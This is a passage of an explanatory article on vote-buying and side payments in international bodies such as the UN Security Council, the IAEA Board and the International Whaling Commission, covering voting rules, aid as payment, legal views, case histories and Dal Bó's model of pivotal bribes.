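# Vote-Buying and Side Payments in International Organizations

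## How international bodies vote and what money moves around them

Vote buying in international organizations means giving a government something of value, unrelated to the question being decided, in return for its vote, abstention or absence. Governments and campaigners have alleged it for decades, notably at the UN Security Council and the International Whaling Commission. It also matters for a newer proposal for several states to jointly hold the cryptographic keys that set the rules on AI chips, because whoever bought enough of the key holders would control the rules.

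How many votes a buyer needs depends on the voting rule, and the bodies that researchers have studied most closely have quite different ones.

### Three voting rules

The Security Council can impose sanctions and authorise military force, and its decisions bind every UN member state. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have permanent seats on the 15-member council, and the other ten members are elected for two-year terms. A candidate for an elected seat is first nominated by its regional group and then needs the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly (Kuziemko and Werker 2006, *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*). Five elected members leave each year and cannot stand again immediately.

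A UN Security Council resolution needs nine votes in favour, and on non-procedural matters any of the five permanent members can veto it by voting no. The Council has long treated a permanent member's abstention as not being a veto, although the UN Charter requires the permanent members' "concurring votes". The International Court of Justice accepted this practice in 1971.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Its 35-member Board of Governors approves the inspection agreements and supervises the inspections. Some Board members are elected and the outgoing Board designates the others, but sources differ on how many there are of each. Article VI of the IAEA Statute gives no total for the designated seats. Under that article, the outgoing Board designates the ten IAEA members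 most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced member from any of eight world regions that has none of those ten, so the total depends on where the ten are.

The IAEA Board of Governors currently has 13 designated and 22 elected members, according to *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the Board's composition published by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile, *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, gives the same split. The conflicting figure of 12 designated members probably dates from before 1984, when China took a designated seat and the Board grew from 34 to 35 members.

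Designated members serve one year, but the Board can pick them again without limit. Elected members serve two years and then have to give up their elected seats for at least a term. Iran has complained of a "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" of advanced nuclear states. Mayhew counts 12 IAEA members that belong to no regional group and so cannot stand for election. A 1999 amendment would enlarge the Board to 43, but two-thirds of all IAEA members must accept it, as the IAEA's *What you need to know about the Amendment to Article VI* explains. By 2025, 68 members had accepted it, out of the 120 needed.

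No member of the IAEA Board has a veto. Under the *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, most decisions require a simple majority of the governors voting. The budget, the appointment of the Director General and a few other matters require two-thirds. Abstainers count as not voting, and a tied proposal fails.

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) is the easiest of the three to join. A government sends written notice to the United States, which keeps the treaty, and then has one vote, like every other member. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Alberts, 2026) reports that the commission had 89 member governments at its October 2026 meeting. Many member countries have never caught a whale, and some have no coastline.

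The whaling commission needs three-quarters of the members voting to change the Schedule, the annex that fixes catch limits, seasons, protected species and sanctuaries. Everything else takes a simple majority. These rules are in Article III of the *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling*, and the Centre for International Law's text and the official US print on GovInfo both give the three-quarters figure. *Foreign Aid and Voting in International Organizations* (Dippel 2015), an economist's study of aid and whaling votes, wrongly puts the threshold for major decisions at two-thirds. A member that objects in time to a change in the Schedule is not bound by it, so even a buyer who secures a three-quarters majority cannot force a new rule on a government that objects.

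| Body | Members | Who has a vote | Votes needed | An abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | 15 | 5 permanent, 10 elected for two years | 9 in favour and no veto | counts the same as a "no" from an elected member |
| IAEA Board of Governors | 35 | 13 designated, 22 elected for two years | majority of those voting; two-thirds for the budget and a few other matters | drops out of the count |
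| International Whaling Commission | 89 | every state that joins | majority of those voting; three-quarters to change whaling rules | drops out of the count |

A buyer also needs to know whether the seller voted as agreed. This is easy in the whaling commission, where voting is open. According to Dippel, Japan proposed a secret ballot at every meeting from 2001 to 2006, without success. The IAEA Board normally meets in private, but members can see how the others voted because governors vote by show of hands, or by roll call if one of them asks, on everything except elections, which are secret.

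### Coalitions and pivotal votes

The simplest voting rule to analyse is a k-of-n rule, under which a decision needs k of the n votes. If five states share control of something and any three can act, n is 5 and k is 3. A controlling coalition, which can pass a decision by itself, needs k members, or three in this case. A blocking coalition, which can stop a decision, needs n−k+1 members. That is also three here, because if three states refuse, only two are left.

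If k rises to 4, controlling the group takes four states, but blocking it takes only two. These two numbers add up to n+1 for any k, so raising k makes the group harder to capture but easier to paralyse.

A vote is pivotal if changing it would change the outcome. Under the three-of-five rule, if the states split three to two in favour, each supporter is pivotal because the decision would fail if any one of them changed sides. Neither opponent is pivotal. If the states split four to one, no state is pivotal. Whether a state is pivotal therefore depends on how the others vote, and a state asked for its vote in advance may not know whether that vote will matter.

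A Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. If all five vote in favour, the resolution needs four of the ten elected members, and seven can block it by withholding their votes. If two permanent members abstain and the other three vote in favour, it needs six elected members, and five can block it. Each abstention by a permanent member adds one to the number of elected members' votes a sponsor needs.

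How much is an elected member's vote worth, then? One answer is almost nothing. Kuziemko and Werker cite a 1996 calculation by Barry O'Neill using the Shapley–Shubik index, a standard measure of voting power. The index imagines the members joining a coalition one at a time in random order and asks how often each member is the one whose arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. On the Council, an elected member does this only if it arrives ninth, after all five permanent members and exactly three other elected ones. Of all possible orders, the share in which that happens is

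C(9,3) × 8! × 6! / 15! ≈ 0.0019,

where C(9,3) = 84 is the number of ways to choose the three elected members that came earlier. That is under 0.2 percent of the total power for each elected member, against 19.6 percent for each permanent one.

An elected member's vote can still be worth paying for. The index treats every order of arrival as equally likely, so it mostly measures the power to obstruct. A permanent member already has that power and never needs to buy it, except perhaps to avoid the embarrassment of a lone veto. But it cannot pass anything by itself. Even with the support of the other four permanent members, it needs four more votes, which only elected members can supply.

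In the whaling commission and the IAEA Board, the number of votes needed to pass a resolution depends on how many members vote. On the IAEA Board, a resolution needs 18 votes if all 35 governors vote, but only 13 if ten abstain. It is therefore also worth paying members to abstain or stay away.

The effect is stronger under the commission's three-quarters rule. A change to the Schedule passes when there are at least three votes in favour for every vote against. Persuading an opponent to miss the vote therefore reduces the number of "yes" votes needed by three, while persuading an abstainer to vote "yes" adds only one.

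At the IWC's September 2024 meeting in Lima, Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay sought a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic. Stanway's *South Atlantic whale sanctuary plan blocked at international meeting* reports 40 votes for and 14 against, and The Maritime Executive's *IWC Member States Block Plans to Restart Commercial Whaling* reports three abstentions. The 40 votes were 74.1 percent of those cast, just short of the required three quarters. Each of the 14 opponents was pivotal, because if any one of them had abstained, the sanctuary would have passed by 40 to 13, or 75.5 percent. A yes vote from one of the three abstainers would not have been enough, since 41 to 14 is still below three quarters. The title of dpa/GNA's *South Atlantic whale sanctuary proposal fails by one vote at IWC* is therefore correct only if the one vote was an opponent's. The proposal failed again in October 2026.

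Under a simple majority the margin can be just as thin. At the 2006 meeting in St Kitts, the commission voted 33 to 32 to adopt a declaration that called the ban on commercial whaling "no longer necessary", according to *Japan seize majority at whaling commission*, a campaign group's press release on Scoop. The declaration would have failed if any one of the 33 had voted no. But it could not lift the ban, which is part of the Schedule and can be changed only by a three-quarters majority, and the pro-whaling side was still a long way short of that.

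### The currencies of payment

Most of the statistical evidence on vote-buying concerns money that governments and international agencies hand out anyway, rather than cash bribes. Because they give this money for many reasons, a payment for a vote is easy to disguise and hard to prove.

Bilateral aid, from one government to another, is the most direct form. Kuziemko and Werker's US figures combine economic and military assistance and include both grants and loans. This money can move quickly. The administration has discretion over some of it, and Congress can set a minimum for a named country and require distribution within 30 days of the law's passage. Donors can also threaten to withdraw aid. Yemen lost US aid after it refused to support the use of force against Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War.

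Aid can also go through an international agency. UN bodies such as the children's fund UNICEF and the World Food Programme run their own programmes, and the Security Council has no authority over their budgets, but a powerful member may still have influence there. Kuziemko and Werker describe UNICEF as long controlled by the United States. The US aid data record money when the government commits it, while the UN data record it when the agency pays it out, so a UN payment can appear a year after the decision behind it.

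The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments short of foreign currency, and the World Bank lends for development projects and economic reforms. Both weight their members' votes largely by financial stake, and the United States has the largest share in each. A major shareholder can therefore try to steer a loan towards a friendly government while spending little of its own money. Dippel's survey of earlier work lists IMF and World Bank loans, along with US aid, as money that researchers have linked to a seat on the Council.

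Easier loan conditions can serve as a side payment. The IMF usually pays in instalments and releases each one only if the borrower keeps to agreed policies, such as a smaller budget deficit or an end to fuel subsidies. These policies can cause a government serious political trouble at home, so fewer or softer conditions are a valuable benefit, but one that doesn't appear in data on aid flows.

At the IAEA, votes could be traded for technical cooperation, the Agency's own programme of training, equipment and expert advice for member states in fields that include cancer treatment, agriculture and nuclear power. The Statute forbids the Agency to attach political conditions to this help that are incompatible with the Statute's provisions, so trading a project for a vote would be hard to reconcile with it. But the Statute also has the Board consider members' requests for project assistance. The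 same Board votes on inspections, and its members include states with an interest in receiving help.

### Comparing a country with itself

Regional powers such as Brazil serve on the Security Council often, while small or isolated states rarely do. Whatever gets a country elected may also attract aid, so a finding that members receive more aid than other countries would, on its own, be very weak evidence that the seat brings the aid.

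A made-up example shows how badly the simple comparison can mislead. Country A receives $100 million in an ordinary year and $110 million in a year on the Council. Country B receives $10 million and $11 million, so a seat raises aid by 10 percent for both. Over twenty years, A spends eight years on the Council and B spends two. Average aid across both countries is $90.2 million in Council years and $46 million in other years. A seat appears to nearly double a country's aid, but only because A, the larger recipient, accounts for most of the Council years.

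Country fixed effects are the usual remedy, and most of the evidence on vote buying relies on them. The method gives each country its own baseline and asks how far aid departs from that baseline when the country takes a seat. Stripped down, the equation that Kuziemko and Werker estimate is

ln(aid) = b × (on the Council) + country baseline + year baseline + other controls + error.

The country baseline accounts for everything about a country that stays the same, such as its size, its location or an old alliance, and the year baseline accounts for whatever changes for all countries at once, such as a worldwide cut in aid budgets. With both included, b measures the change that comes with the seat.

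Adding baselines and controls greatly reduces the estimated effect of a seat on aid in Kuziemko and Werker's data on US aid from 1946 to 2001. Without them, b is 1.53, which would mean that a seat multiplies aid by 4.6. With country and year baselines and regional trends, b drops to 0.47, a 59 percent increase in aid. Dippel reran two earlier studies that had linked Japanese aid to whaling votes, and reports that neither result held up once he added recipient fixed effects or allowed for one country's figures in different years not being independent.

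Country fixed effects control only for differences between countries that stay constant over time. If a new government opens its country to the world, wins a Council seat and attracts donors within the same few years, the estimated effect of the seat will include aid that had other causes. Researchers therefore also check whether the extra aid arrives with the election and stops when the term ends.

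## What counts as buying a vote

Vote buying requires a buyer, a voter, an unrelated benefit, and a link between the benefit and the vote. Extra aid during a term on the Security Council does not prove that a government sold its vote, because donors may take more notice of a country that has become important.

Legal scholars define vote buying differently. *International Vote Buying* (Lockwood 2013) covers exchanges of something valuable for a vote or decision that concerns the wider community of states. *Vote-Trading in International Institutions* (Eldar 2008) covers any benefit that depends on voting for a particular outcome, and it includes threats to withdraw a benefit as well as offers to provide one. Eldar calls all such deals "vote-trading", a term that usually means swapping one vote for another.

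### The four parts

In 2008 Iran allegedly gave the Solomon Islands $200,000 for future votes against Israel in the UN General Assembly. If the story is true, it has every element of vote-buying: Iran is the buyer, the Solomon Islands is the voter, the money is unrelated to Israel, and it was given in exchange for votes. The evidence is thin, though, because Lockwood relies on a press report and describes the money as paid in one passage and as allegedly promised in another.

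The voter has to be the state. If the money goes to an ambassador personally, that is ordinary bribery, which criminal law already covers.

It is harder to say when a payment is unrelated to the question. The Montreal Protocol restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and its fund, worth $2.55 billion when Lockwood wrote, helps developing countries comply. A government that joined because of the fund did not sell its consent, since the money covers a cost the treaty creates.

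A reported American offer to China in 2010 is less clear. The United States wanted China's vote for sanctions on Iran, but China depended heavily on Iranian oil, so the Americans offered guaranteed supplies from elsewhere. Lockwood points out that such an offer may reduce bias, because it lets China judge the sanctions without worrying about its fuel. But the deal allegedly also included drilling rights in the Gulf. Replacement oil would leave China about where it started, while drilling rights would leave it better off than if nobody had proposed sanctions, so that extra benefit looks like payment for its vote. A fund is compensation if it pays every country that bears a cost, but it is at least partly a payment for votes if only countries that vote yes can collect.

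The link between a payment and a vote is usually the hardest part to prove. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States wanted a Security Council resolution authorising force, and six elected members were undecided: Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan. Angola had long wanted help rebuilding after its civil war. Its ambassador told reporters that nobody was tying this request to Iraq, "but it is all happening at the same time". The White House denied offering anything in exchange for votes.

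The six never agreed to support the resolution, and the United States did not get it. Eldar notes that the United States does not seem to have carried out the punishments it threatened. Chile signed a trade agreement with the United States later in 2003, and Angola, Cameroon and Guinea received American trade preferences in 2004 and 2005. Either the benefits had never depended on the votes, or the United States decided not to enforce the condition.

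A payment did not buy a vote if it would have been made regardless of how the recipient voted. If the recipient would have voted the same way without the payment, the vote may still have been bought, but the buyer wasted its money.

### What looks similar but is not

Aid to a friend and payment for votes can produce the same correlation between aid and voting. Israel gives the Federated States of Micronesia technical help with agriculture and health, and Micronesia votes reliably with Israel at the UN. Lockwood observes that this differs from the alleged Iranian deal only if buying friendship differs from buying votes. The two do differ if the aid would continue after a hostile vote, but an outsider can't observe that unless the recipient casts one.

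Persuasion changes what a voter believes about a proposal, while a payment leaves that belief unchanged. An argument takes the same effort to make whether or not anyone accepts it, and opponents can check and answer it.

In vote trading, members exchange votes for other votes. In 1994 the United States wanted the Council to authorise force to restore Haiti's elected government, and Russia wanted the UN to recognise its peacekeepers in Georgia. Eldar reports strong indications that each agreed not to block the other's resolution. Such swaps favour rich members less than cash payments do, because every member starts with the same number of votes. Perhaps for that reason, many legal systems that ban the sale of votes tolerate swaps. In 2007 a US appeals court protected vote-swapping websites as free speech because no money changed hands.

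China also dropped its opposition to the Haiti resolution. According to Eldar, the United States had helped China get World Bank loans by abstaining when the Bank voted on them, and had given it assurances related to Taiwan. Eldar classes a vote on a loan as a form of vote trading, since the American side of the bargain was also a vote. But China received World Bank money unrelated to Haiti, so the deal was vote buying if judged by what the seller received.

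### Other things a buyer can purchase

Sometimes a buyer does not need a yes vote. China's abstention was enough on Haiti, and it can also be worth paying an opponent to be absent.

A government can also buy the vote of a state that would otherwise have had none. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a state that falls two years behind with its dues can lose its vote in the General Assembly. When Australia lost an election for a Security Council seat in 1996, its ambassador suggested that somebody had paid the dues of states in arrears on the understanding that they would vote a certain way. Australian officials accused Portugal, which won a seat, of doing this for six African countries. Japan faces a similar accusation of paying countries to join the whaling commission, but denies buying votes there.

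Candidates can buy several things in Council elections. In 2006 Japan pledged $410 million in aid to Pacific island states at a summit, and their leaders backed its bid for a Council seat. The ballot is secret, so candidates can't check which states kept their promises. Eldar cites an estimate that states break about 10 percent of written promises and 20 percent of spoken ones, too few to end vote-buying.

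A candidate could also pay a rival to withdraw instead of winning over the electors one by one. Withdrawals can decide elections, as in 2006, when Guatemala and Venezuela were still deadlocked after 47 rounds of voting and both stood aside for Panama. Nothing in Lockwood's account suggests that anyone paid them to do so.

The charter of the Board of Peace, which Donald Trump launched in January 2026 with himself as chairman, exempts a member state from the three-year limit on membership if it contributes more than $1 billion in cash in the first year. Other members serve for up to three years, and the chairman can renew their terms. The White House denied that there was a minimum fee for joining and described the offer as permanent membership for countries that showed deep commitment.

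A $1 billion contribution on those terms is not vote buying. The terms are public, the money goes to the organization, and the contributor remains free to vote as it likes, as with weighted voting in the International Monetary Fund. It would be vote buying if one government paid the $1 billion for another and expected its support in return. The renewal rule may matter more. A member that has not paid needs the chairman's goodwill to stay on, so it has a reason to vote his way even if nobody pays for its vote. But the Board's decisions also need the chairman's approval, so a majority of bought members could not overrule him.

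### Bribes and threats

The best-known case of a government losing money over its vote is that of Yemen, which refused to sell. On 29 November 1990 (Lockwood gives the year as 1991), the Security Council adopted Resolution 678, which authorised force against Iraq unless it left Kuwait. Twelve members voted in favour, Cuba and Yemen voted against, and China abstained. The American secretary of state, James Baker, allegedly told Yemen's ambassador that it was the most expensive "no" he had ever cast. The United States then ended its aid to Yemen, which Eldar puts at $70 million a year.

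By Eldar's account, the United States promised financial aid to four other members, Colombia, Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia and Zaire, in return for their support. It promised the Soviet Union that it would keep the Baltic states out of a summit in Paris and persuade Kuwait and Saudi Arabia to help with overdue Soviet debts. It promised China an end to trade sanctions and support for a World Bank loan of $114.3 million.

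The resolution passed with three votes to spare, so Yemen's vote was not pivotal. Cutting off the aid could show other governments what a future "no" might cost them, though it could not change Yemen's vote.

Lockwood thinks the distinction between threatening to stop aid and offering to continue it is purely formal. A donor can't take back money it has already handed over, so in both cases the voter gets future aid if it complies and none if it doesn't. But the starting point differs. A government that had counted on $70 million ends up poorer if it refuses, while one that turns down a new offer is no worse off than before.

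For the buyer the difference is one of cost. As the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960, a promise is costly when it succeeds and a threat is costly when it fails. Suppose that a buyer approaches n states and a share p of them comply. If it promised each of them b, it has to pay

n × p × b.

If it instead threatened each of them with a punishment that costs the buyer t to carry out, it has to spend

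n × (1 − p) × t.

If there are ten states, and a bribe (b) and a punishment (t) each cost the buyer $5 million, then bribing nine states that comply costs $45 million, while punishing the one that refuses costs $5 million. If only two comply, the bribes cost $10 million and the punishments $40 million. Threats are cheaper when the probability that a state complies (p) is greater than t/(t + b), which is one half here, so a buyer that expects most states to comply will prefer threats.

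Stopping aid is an unusually cheap punishment because the donor saves the money. The donor may lose influence and goodwill, but the saving makes its threat easy to believe.

Researchers studying vote buying can't see a successful threat to cut aid in aid statistics, because the aid continues as before. The statistics can show a successful bribe, which appears as a payment, and a failed threat, which appears as a cut.

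### The shipping vote of 2025

In October 2025 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, met in London to vote on the Net-Zero Framework, a set of rules that would have charged ships for emissions above set limits. The United States openly opposed it. Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025) traces the American warnings from a hint of "reciprocal measures" in April to a detailed list on the eve of the meeting. The list included limits on port access and visas, port fees, and sanctions, all against countries that supported the plan.

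According to ESG Today's *International Agreement to Decarbonize Shipping Delayed After Threats from U.S.*, Singapore proposed postponing a decision on the plan for a year, and Saudi Arabia called for a vote on the proposal, which passed 57 to 49 with 21 abstentions. The meeting never voted on the plan itself. Nine of the abstainers could have defeated the motion by voting against it.

In this case the link was explicit, because the United States said publicly which position would bring punishment. But nobody reported a payment, so it was a threat and not a purchase in the narrow sense. Eldar's wider definition would cover much of it, because he excludes only "direct coercion", meaning a threat to do something that international law forbids. States generally have wide discretion over visas and port fees.

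It is unclear how many votes the threats changed. Delegates from developing countries called the pressure "bullying", gCaptain reported, and the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, claimed the result as a victory. Unnamed diplomats quoted in Ships & Ports' *How U.S. Pressure Derailed Adoption of IMO Net-Zero Framework* said that several smaller states had withdrawn their support for fear of retaliation. These accounts suggest that the threats changed votes, but both sides had reasons to exaggerate the effect. The United States wanted to look powerful, and governments that changed their minds could blame Washington.

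There are other explanations too. Greece and Cyprus, which abstained, have large shipping industries that would have had to pay the new charges. The United States also argued its case on the merits. King & Spalding's *Impacts of Postponed IMO Vote on Global Carbon Pricing Rules on Shipping* (2025) mentions that the United States submitted an impact assessment on the plan's economic burden. A delay is also easier to support than a rejection, especially for a government that had backed the plan earlier.

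The IMO said the session would reconvene after 12 months, and King & Spalding gave October 2026 as the date for the new vote. A postponement suits a government that relies on threats, because it can spend almost nothing to repeat a threat it has not carried out. A buyer who had paid for 57 votes might have had to pay again a year later.

### The case for tolerating side payments

The argument in favour starts from the fact that states care about some questions far more than others, while most international bodies give each member one vote. It runs as follows:

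1. Equal votes record which side a state is on, but not how much it cares.
2. A state that sells its vote freely prefers the payment to the vote, and the buyer prefers the vote to the money.
3. The deal therefore leaves both of them better off.
4. No other state was entitled to have the seller vote differently.
5. So payments tend to move decisions towards what the members, taken together, value most.

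Suppose a proposal would cost state A $90 million and bring states B and C $10 million each. Under majority rule it passes by two votes to one, and the three together lose $70 million. If A pays B $20 million to vote no, the proposal fails. B then has $20 million instead of $10 million, A has lost $20 million instead of $90 million, and the group has lost nothing. But C misses out on its $10 million, and nobody compensates it.

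The second step is open to doubt even when a sale looks voluntary. In what Eldar calls coercive tendering, each voter accepts less than its vote is worth because it fears that the others will sell and leave its vote worthless. At the World Trade Organization's 2001 meeting in Doha, 14 developing countries had formed a group to resist parts of the rich countries' agenda. Tanzania reportedly got $3 billion in debt relief, South Africa got about $18 million in assistance, and Mauritius got a non-binding promise of a study programme. The inducements seem to have shrunk as members left, and eventually only India remained. But the group may have been holding out for more than a fair price, in which case the pressure helped to produce a useful agreement. Eldar concludes that the evidence is insufficient to tell which it was.

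The fourth step holds only for what Eldar calls preference-decisions, in which each state may properly pursue its own interests. Trade negotiations are his main example. In judgment-decisions, members are supposed to decide what is best for everyone. He puts the whaling commission in this category, and also the Security Council, because under Article 24 of the UN Charter the Council acts on behalf of all UN members.

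Eldar defends vote-buying differently for judgment-decisions, judging it only by its results. Governments often vote selfishly even when nobody pays them, so a payment can improve a decision. He thinks the American promises in 1990 did so, since they helped free Kuwait under a UN mandate when the United States would probably have acted alone otherwise. He takes the failure to win votes for the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a sign that bad decisions are hard to buy, because governments demand more for their votes and fear for their reputations.

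That is a lot to conclude from a few cases. Eldar warns that unreported deals may differ from those the press covered. The 2003 war was also exceptionally unpopular, and public opinion will offer much less protection on a technical question that few people follow.

### The case against

The main argument against vote buying is that the vote is not the seller's property:

1. A member of a body such as the Security Council votes on behalf of states that have no seat.
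2. Somebody who holds a power for others may not sell it, just as a juror may not sell a verdict.
3. The seller keeps the payment, while the states it represents bear much of the loss and receive nothing.
4. The seller's consent therefore can't justify the deal, because the losers never agreed to it.

The argument's weak point is its comparison of Council members to jurors. Courts exclude jurors who have a stake in the case, but governments sit on the Council even when they have a stake in its decisions, and five of them use a veto to protect their interests. If everybody expects members to vote selfishly, it is less clear what a payment corrupts. Still, a government that votes in its own interest at least considers how the decision will affect it, while one that has sold its vote may have no reason to consider the decision at all.

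The same problem can arise inside the selling country. A government may accept a bad trade rule in return for a loan, spend the loan on its supporters and leave the public to live with the rule. Lockwood adds that leaders who need money now will tend to give too little weight to the effects a rule will have years later.

Lockwood also considers whether vote buying treats poor countries unfairly, and finds the answer less clear than for poor citizens. There are fewer than 200 states, so they can bargain together more easily than millions of voters can. They can also choose which votes to sell. Landlocked Chad, for example, would lose little by selling its vote on seabed rules. Some Pacific island states have supported their economies with income from selling votes.

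She also argues that vote buying makes debate worse, because a buyer doesn't need to convince anyone and a seller stops saying what it thinks. If outsiders come to believe that votes are for sale, they may also stop respecting the decisions. She criticises Eldar for assuming that one can tell which decisions are good without relying on any voting process. And if governments vote so badly that they have to be bribed into good decisions, she argues, the voting system should be changed instead.

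Lockwood does not say whether states should ban the practice. The case for a ban is strongest where a few members act for many others and apply agreed standards, as on the Security Council. It is much weaker where every affected state has a vote and may use it selfishly.

### What treaty law says

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties has rules on corruption and coercion, but they don't cover an ordinary vote in an international body. Under Article 50, a state can escape a treaty if another negotiating state corrupted its representative to obtain its consent. Under Article 51, consent has no legal effect if somebody obtained it by threatening the representative personally. Both articles protect a state against the misuse of its representative, so they don't apply when the government itself takes the money. They also concern consent to a treaty, not a vote on a resolution.

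Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if a state procured it by the threat or use of force in violation of the UN Charter. Some governments wanted the article to cover economic and political pressure as well. The conference that drafted the Convention instead condemned such pressure in a separate, non-binding declaration.

Lockwood found no general rule elsewhere that prohibits states from buying or selling votes. Neither the UN Charter nor the rules of procedure of the General Assembly and the Security Council address the practice. The UN Convention against Corruption deals with individuals who enrich themselves, not with payments into a state's treasury. A 1970 General Assembly declaration condemns economic coercion of other states, but it isn't binding, and Lockwood doubts that an offer of money would count as coercion.

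Much the same is true of threats to withdraw aid. In a case brought by Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that the United States did not breach the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs when it stopped aid to Nicaragua, cut the country's sugar quota and imposed a trade embargo.

The general principles of good faith and abuse of rights do not clearly fill the gap. States must carry out their obligations in good faith, but the Court held in 1988 that good faith creates no obligation where none would otherwise exist. The doctrine of abuse of rights forbids a state to injure another by using a right for a purpose other than the intended one. Applying it to votes would require agreement on what votes are for, and no major international court had considered the question when Lockwood wrote.

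The whaling commission came closer than most bodies to adopting its own rule against vote-buying. In 2001 it passed a resolution that called for good faith and transparency and affirmed that countries should be free to decide their policies without "undue interference or coercion" from others. The resolution imposed no penalty, and Lockwood saw no sign that it had changed how members voted.

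## What a bought vote should cost in theory

No general rule of international law forbids governments from buying votes, so the price may be the bigger obstacle. The price would presumably rise with the size of the body. Influencing a single official takes one bribe, while a committee of 15 that decides by nine votes seems to require nine. On that reasoning, giving a decision to a committee helps protect it from corruption.

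In theory, this reasoning can fail under any voting rule short of unanimity. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó 2004) showed that an outsider can sometimes get a committee to approve something every member opposes while paying almost nothing.

### Three neighbours and a developer

In Dal Bó's example, three neighbours jointly own a green area. A developer wants to buy it very cheaply and cover it with houses, and the sale goes through if at least two of the three vote yes. Each neighbour would then suffer a decision loss, L, which is the same however that neighbour voted. If the developer offered nothing for their votes, all three would vote no.

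Before the vote, the developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus the full amount L if that yes vote turns out to be pivotal. This is a pivotal bribe. What a neighbour ends up with depends on the other two votes:

| The other two votes | This neighbour votes no | This neighbour votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| both no | 0 | a penny |
| one yes, one no | 0 | −L + L + a penny = a penny |
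| both yes | −L | −L + a penny |

Voting yes leaves this neighbour a penny better off in every row. The sale fails in the first row and succeeds in the last however the neighbour votes, so a yes vote only adds the penny. In the middle row the vote decides the sale, and the developer pays the neighbour for the whole loss plus a penny.

All three therefore vote yes. Two votes would have been enough, so nobody's vote was pivotal and the developer doesn't owe anyone L. She gets the land rezoned for three pennies, and the neighbours lose 3L in total.

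Agreeing beforehand to vote no does not protect the neighbours, because each can still gain a penny by breaking the agreement. The sale would go through even if the houses were worth only $10,000 to the developer and losing them cost each neighbour $1 million. A single owner facing the same loss would refuse to sell, but none of the neighbours can prevent the loss by refusing.

The trick would fail if the sale needed all three votes. Any one neighbour could then block the sale, so every vote in a unanimous yes would be pivotal. To get the land, the developer would have to pay all three neighbours in full, for a total of 3L.

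If a decision needs k of n votes, the developer needs to make her offer to only k+1 committee members. When all k+1 vote yes, any one of them could have refused without changing the outcome. The same kind of bribery can thus produce a majority with one vote to spare, a landslide or a unanimous vote, so the tally alone is weak evidence of whether anyone bought the result.

### Making the buyer's task harder

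In a hypothetical committee of 15, nine votes pass a decision and nobody has a veto. Every member opposes the buyer's proposal and would lose $1 million if it passed. With pivotal bribes, the buyer makes offers to ten members and pays ten pennies in total.

Now suppose that each payment can depend only on the member's own vote. A member who might turn out to be decisive will want full compensation, and the buyer has to pay it whether or not the vote was decisive. Dal Bó's price for a simple majority extends to any threshold as

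k × L,

which is $9 million here. This is the price that intuition suggested at the start. The committee was cheap only because the buyer could treat decisive votes differently, and Dal Bó (2007), in the published version of the paper, calls this a key condition.

Members may also care about how they vote, not only about the result. A government that votes the buyer's way may have a bad conscience or face blame at home even if its vote didn't change the result. The buyer can't avoid this vote cost, c, by making votes non-pivotal, because the member bears it every time it votes yes.

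Dal Bó considers two ways to pay. The buyer can bribe just enough members and compensate each for both losses. Or it can offer every member c for a yes vote and a further L if the vote is pivotal, in which case they all vote yes and it pays only c to each. The price is the smaller of

k × (L + c) and n × c.

If c is $100,000, these come to $9.9 million and $1.5 million.

The second figure is higher than necessary in a larger committee. Ten yes votes already leave nobody pivotal, so the buyer can make the second kind of offer to ten members and let the other five vote no. It then pays

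(k + 1) × c,

or $1 million. Dal Bó's main example has three members and needs two votes, so k+1 and n are the same number and the difference doesn't show.

Because L does not appear in this last formula, the buyer would pay only for the members' embarrassment even if each member stood to lose $1 billion. A government is therefore expensive to buy if its own public would punish it for the vote, not merely because it cares a great deal about the outcome.

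But the buyer needs k+1 members who are willing to sell. If six of the 15 would refuse any offer, only nine are left, and all nine are pivotal when they vote yes together. The price then rises from $1 million to $9.9 million, even though six opponents are one too few to block the decision.

### Open and secret voting

A pivotal bribe works only if the buyer can see how members voted. In a secret ballot the buyer sees only the result, so it has to tie its payments to that. Without a vote cost, the price goes back up to k × L. Dal Bó takes this as a reason for secrecy in general elections, where voters are not accountable to anyone else.

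When delegates vote openly, their constituents can punish the ones who sold their votes. Under a secret ballot, constituents see only that the committee made a bad decision. Dal Bó assumes that they would then remove every member, so each member loses L + c when the proposal passes, and the price is k × (L + c).

On that assumption, open voting never makes capture more expensive and often makes it much cheaper. By his n × c formula, a buyer facing the committee of 15 would save money under open voting only if c were below 1.5 times L, but a buyer that pays just ten members saves money whenever c is below nine times L. The case for secrecy is therefore stronger in a large committee than his formula implies.

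The price also depends on the assumption about constituents. If they can't tell which members sold their votes and therefore punish nobody, secrecy removes the vote cost and the price is k × L. Suppose members hardly care about the decision, so L is only $20,000, but would face $100,000 worth of blame for an open yes vote. Ten open votes cost $1 million, while a secret majority costs $180,000. This may help explain why Japan, the alleged buyer in the whaling commission, kept proposing secret ballots. But a government that only wanted to shield its allies from protest would have proposed the same thing.

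Dal Bó also sees a long-run benefit in open voting. If voters at home can identify the members who sold their votes, they can replace those members and keep the honest ones, so the committee improves over time. This works only if the voters can recognise a bad decision. It also fails if the buyer can pay the voters themselves, for example with public projects in their district. Foreign aid can have the same effect between states, since a new hospital may please the people who would otherwise complain about the vote.

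As evidence, he points out that votes were secret at the German Bundesbank and the European Central Bank, whose board members represent areas or countries. Votes were open at the Bank of England, the Bank of Japan and the US Federal Reserve, where he thinks loyalties to an area or country matter less. This is weak support for the theory, because there are only five banks and they differ in many other ways.

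### Pacts and rule changes

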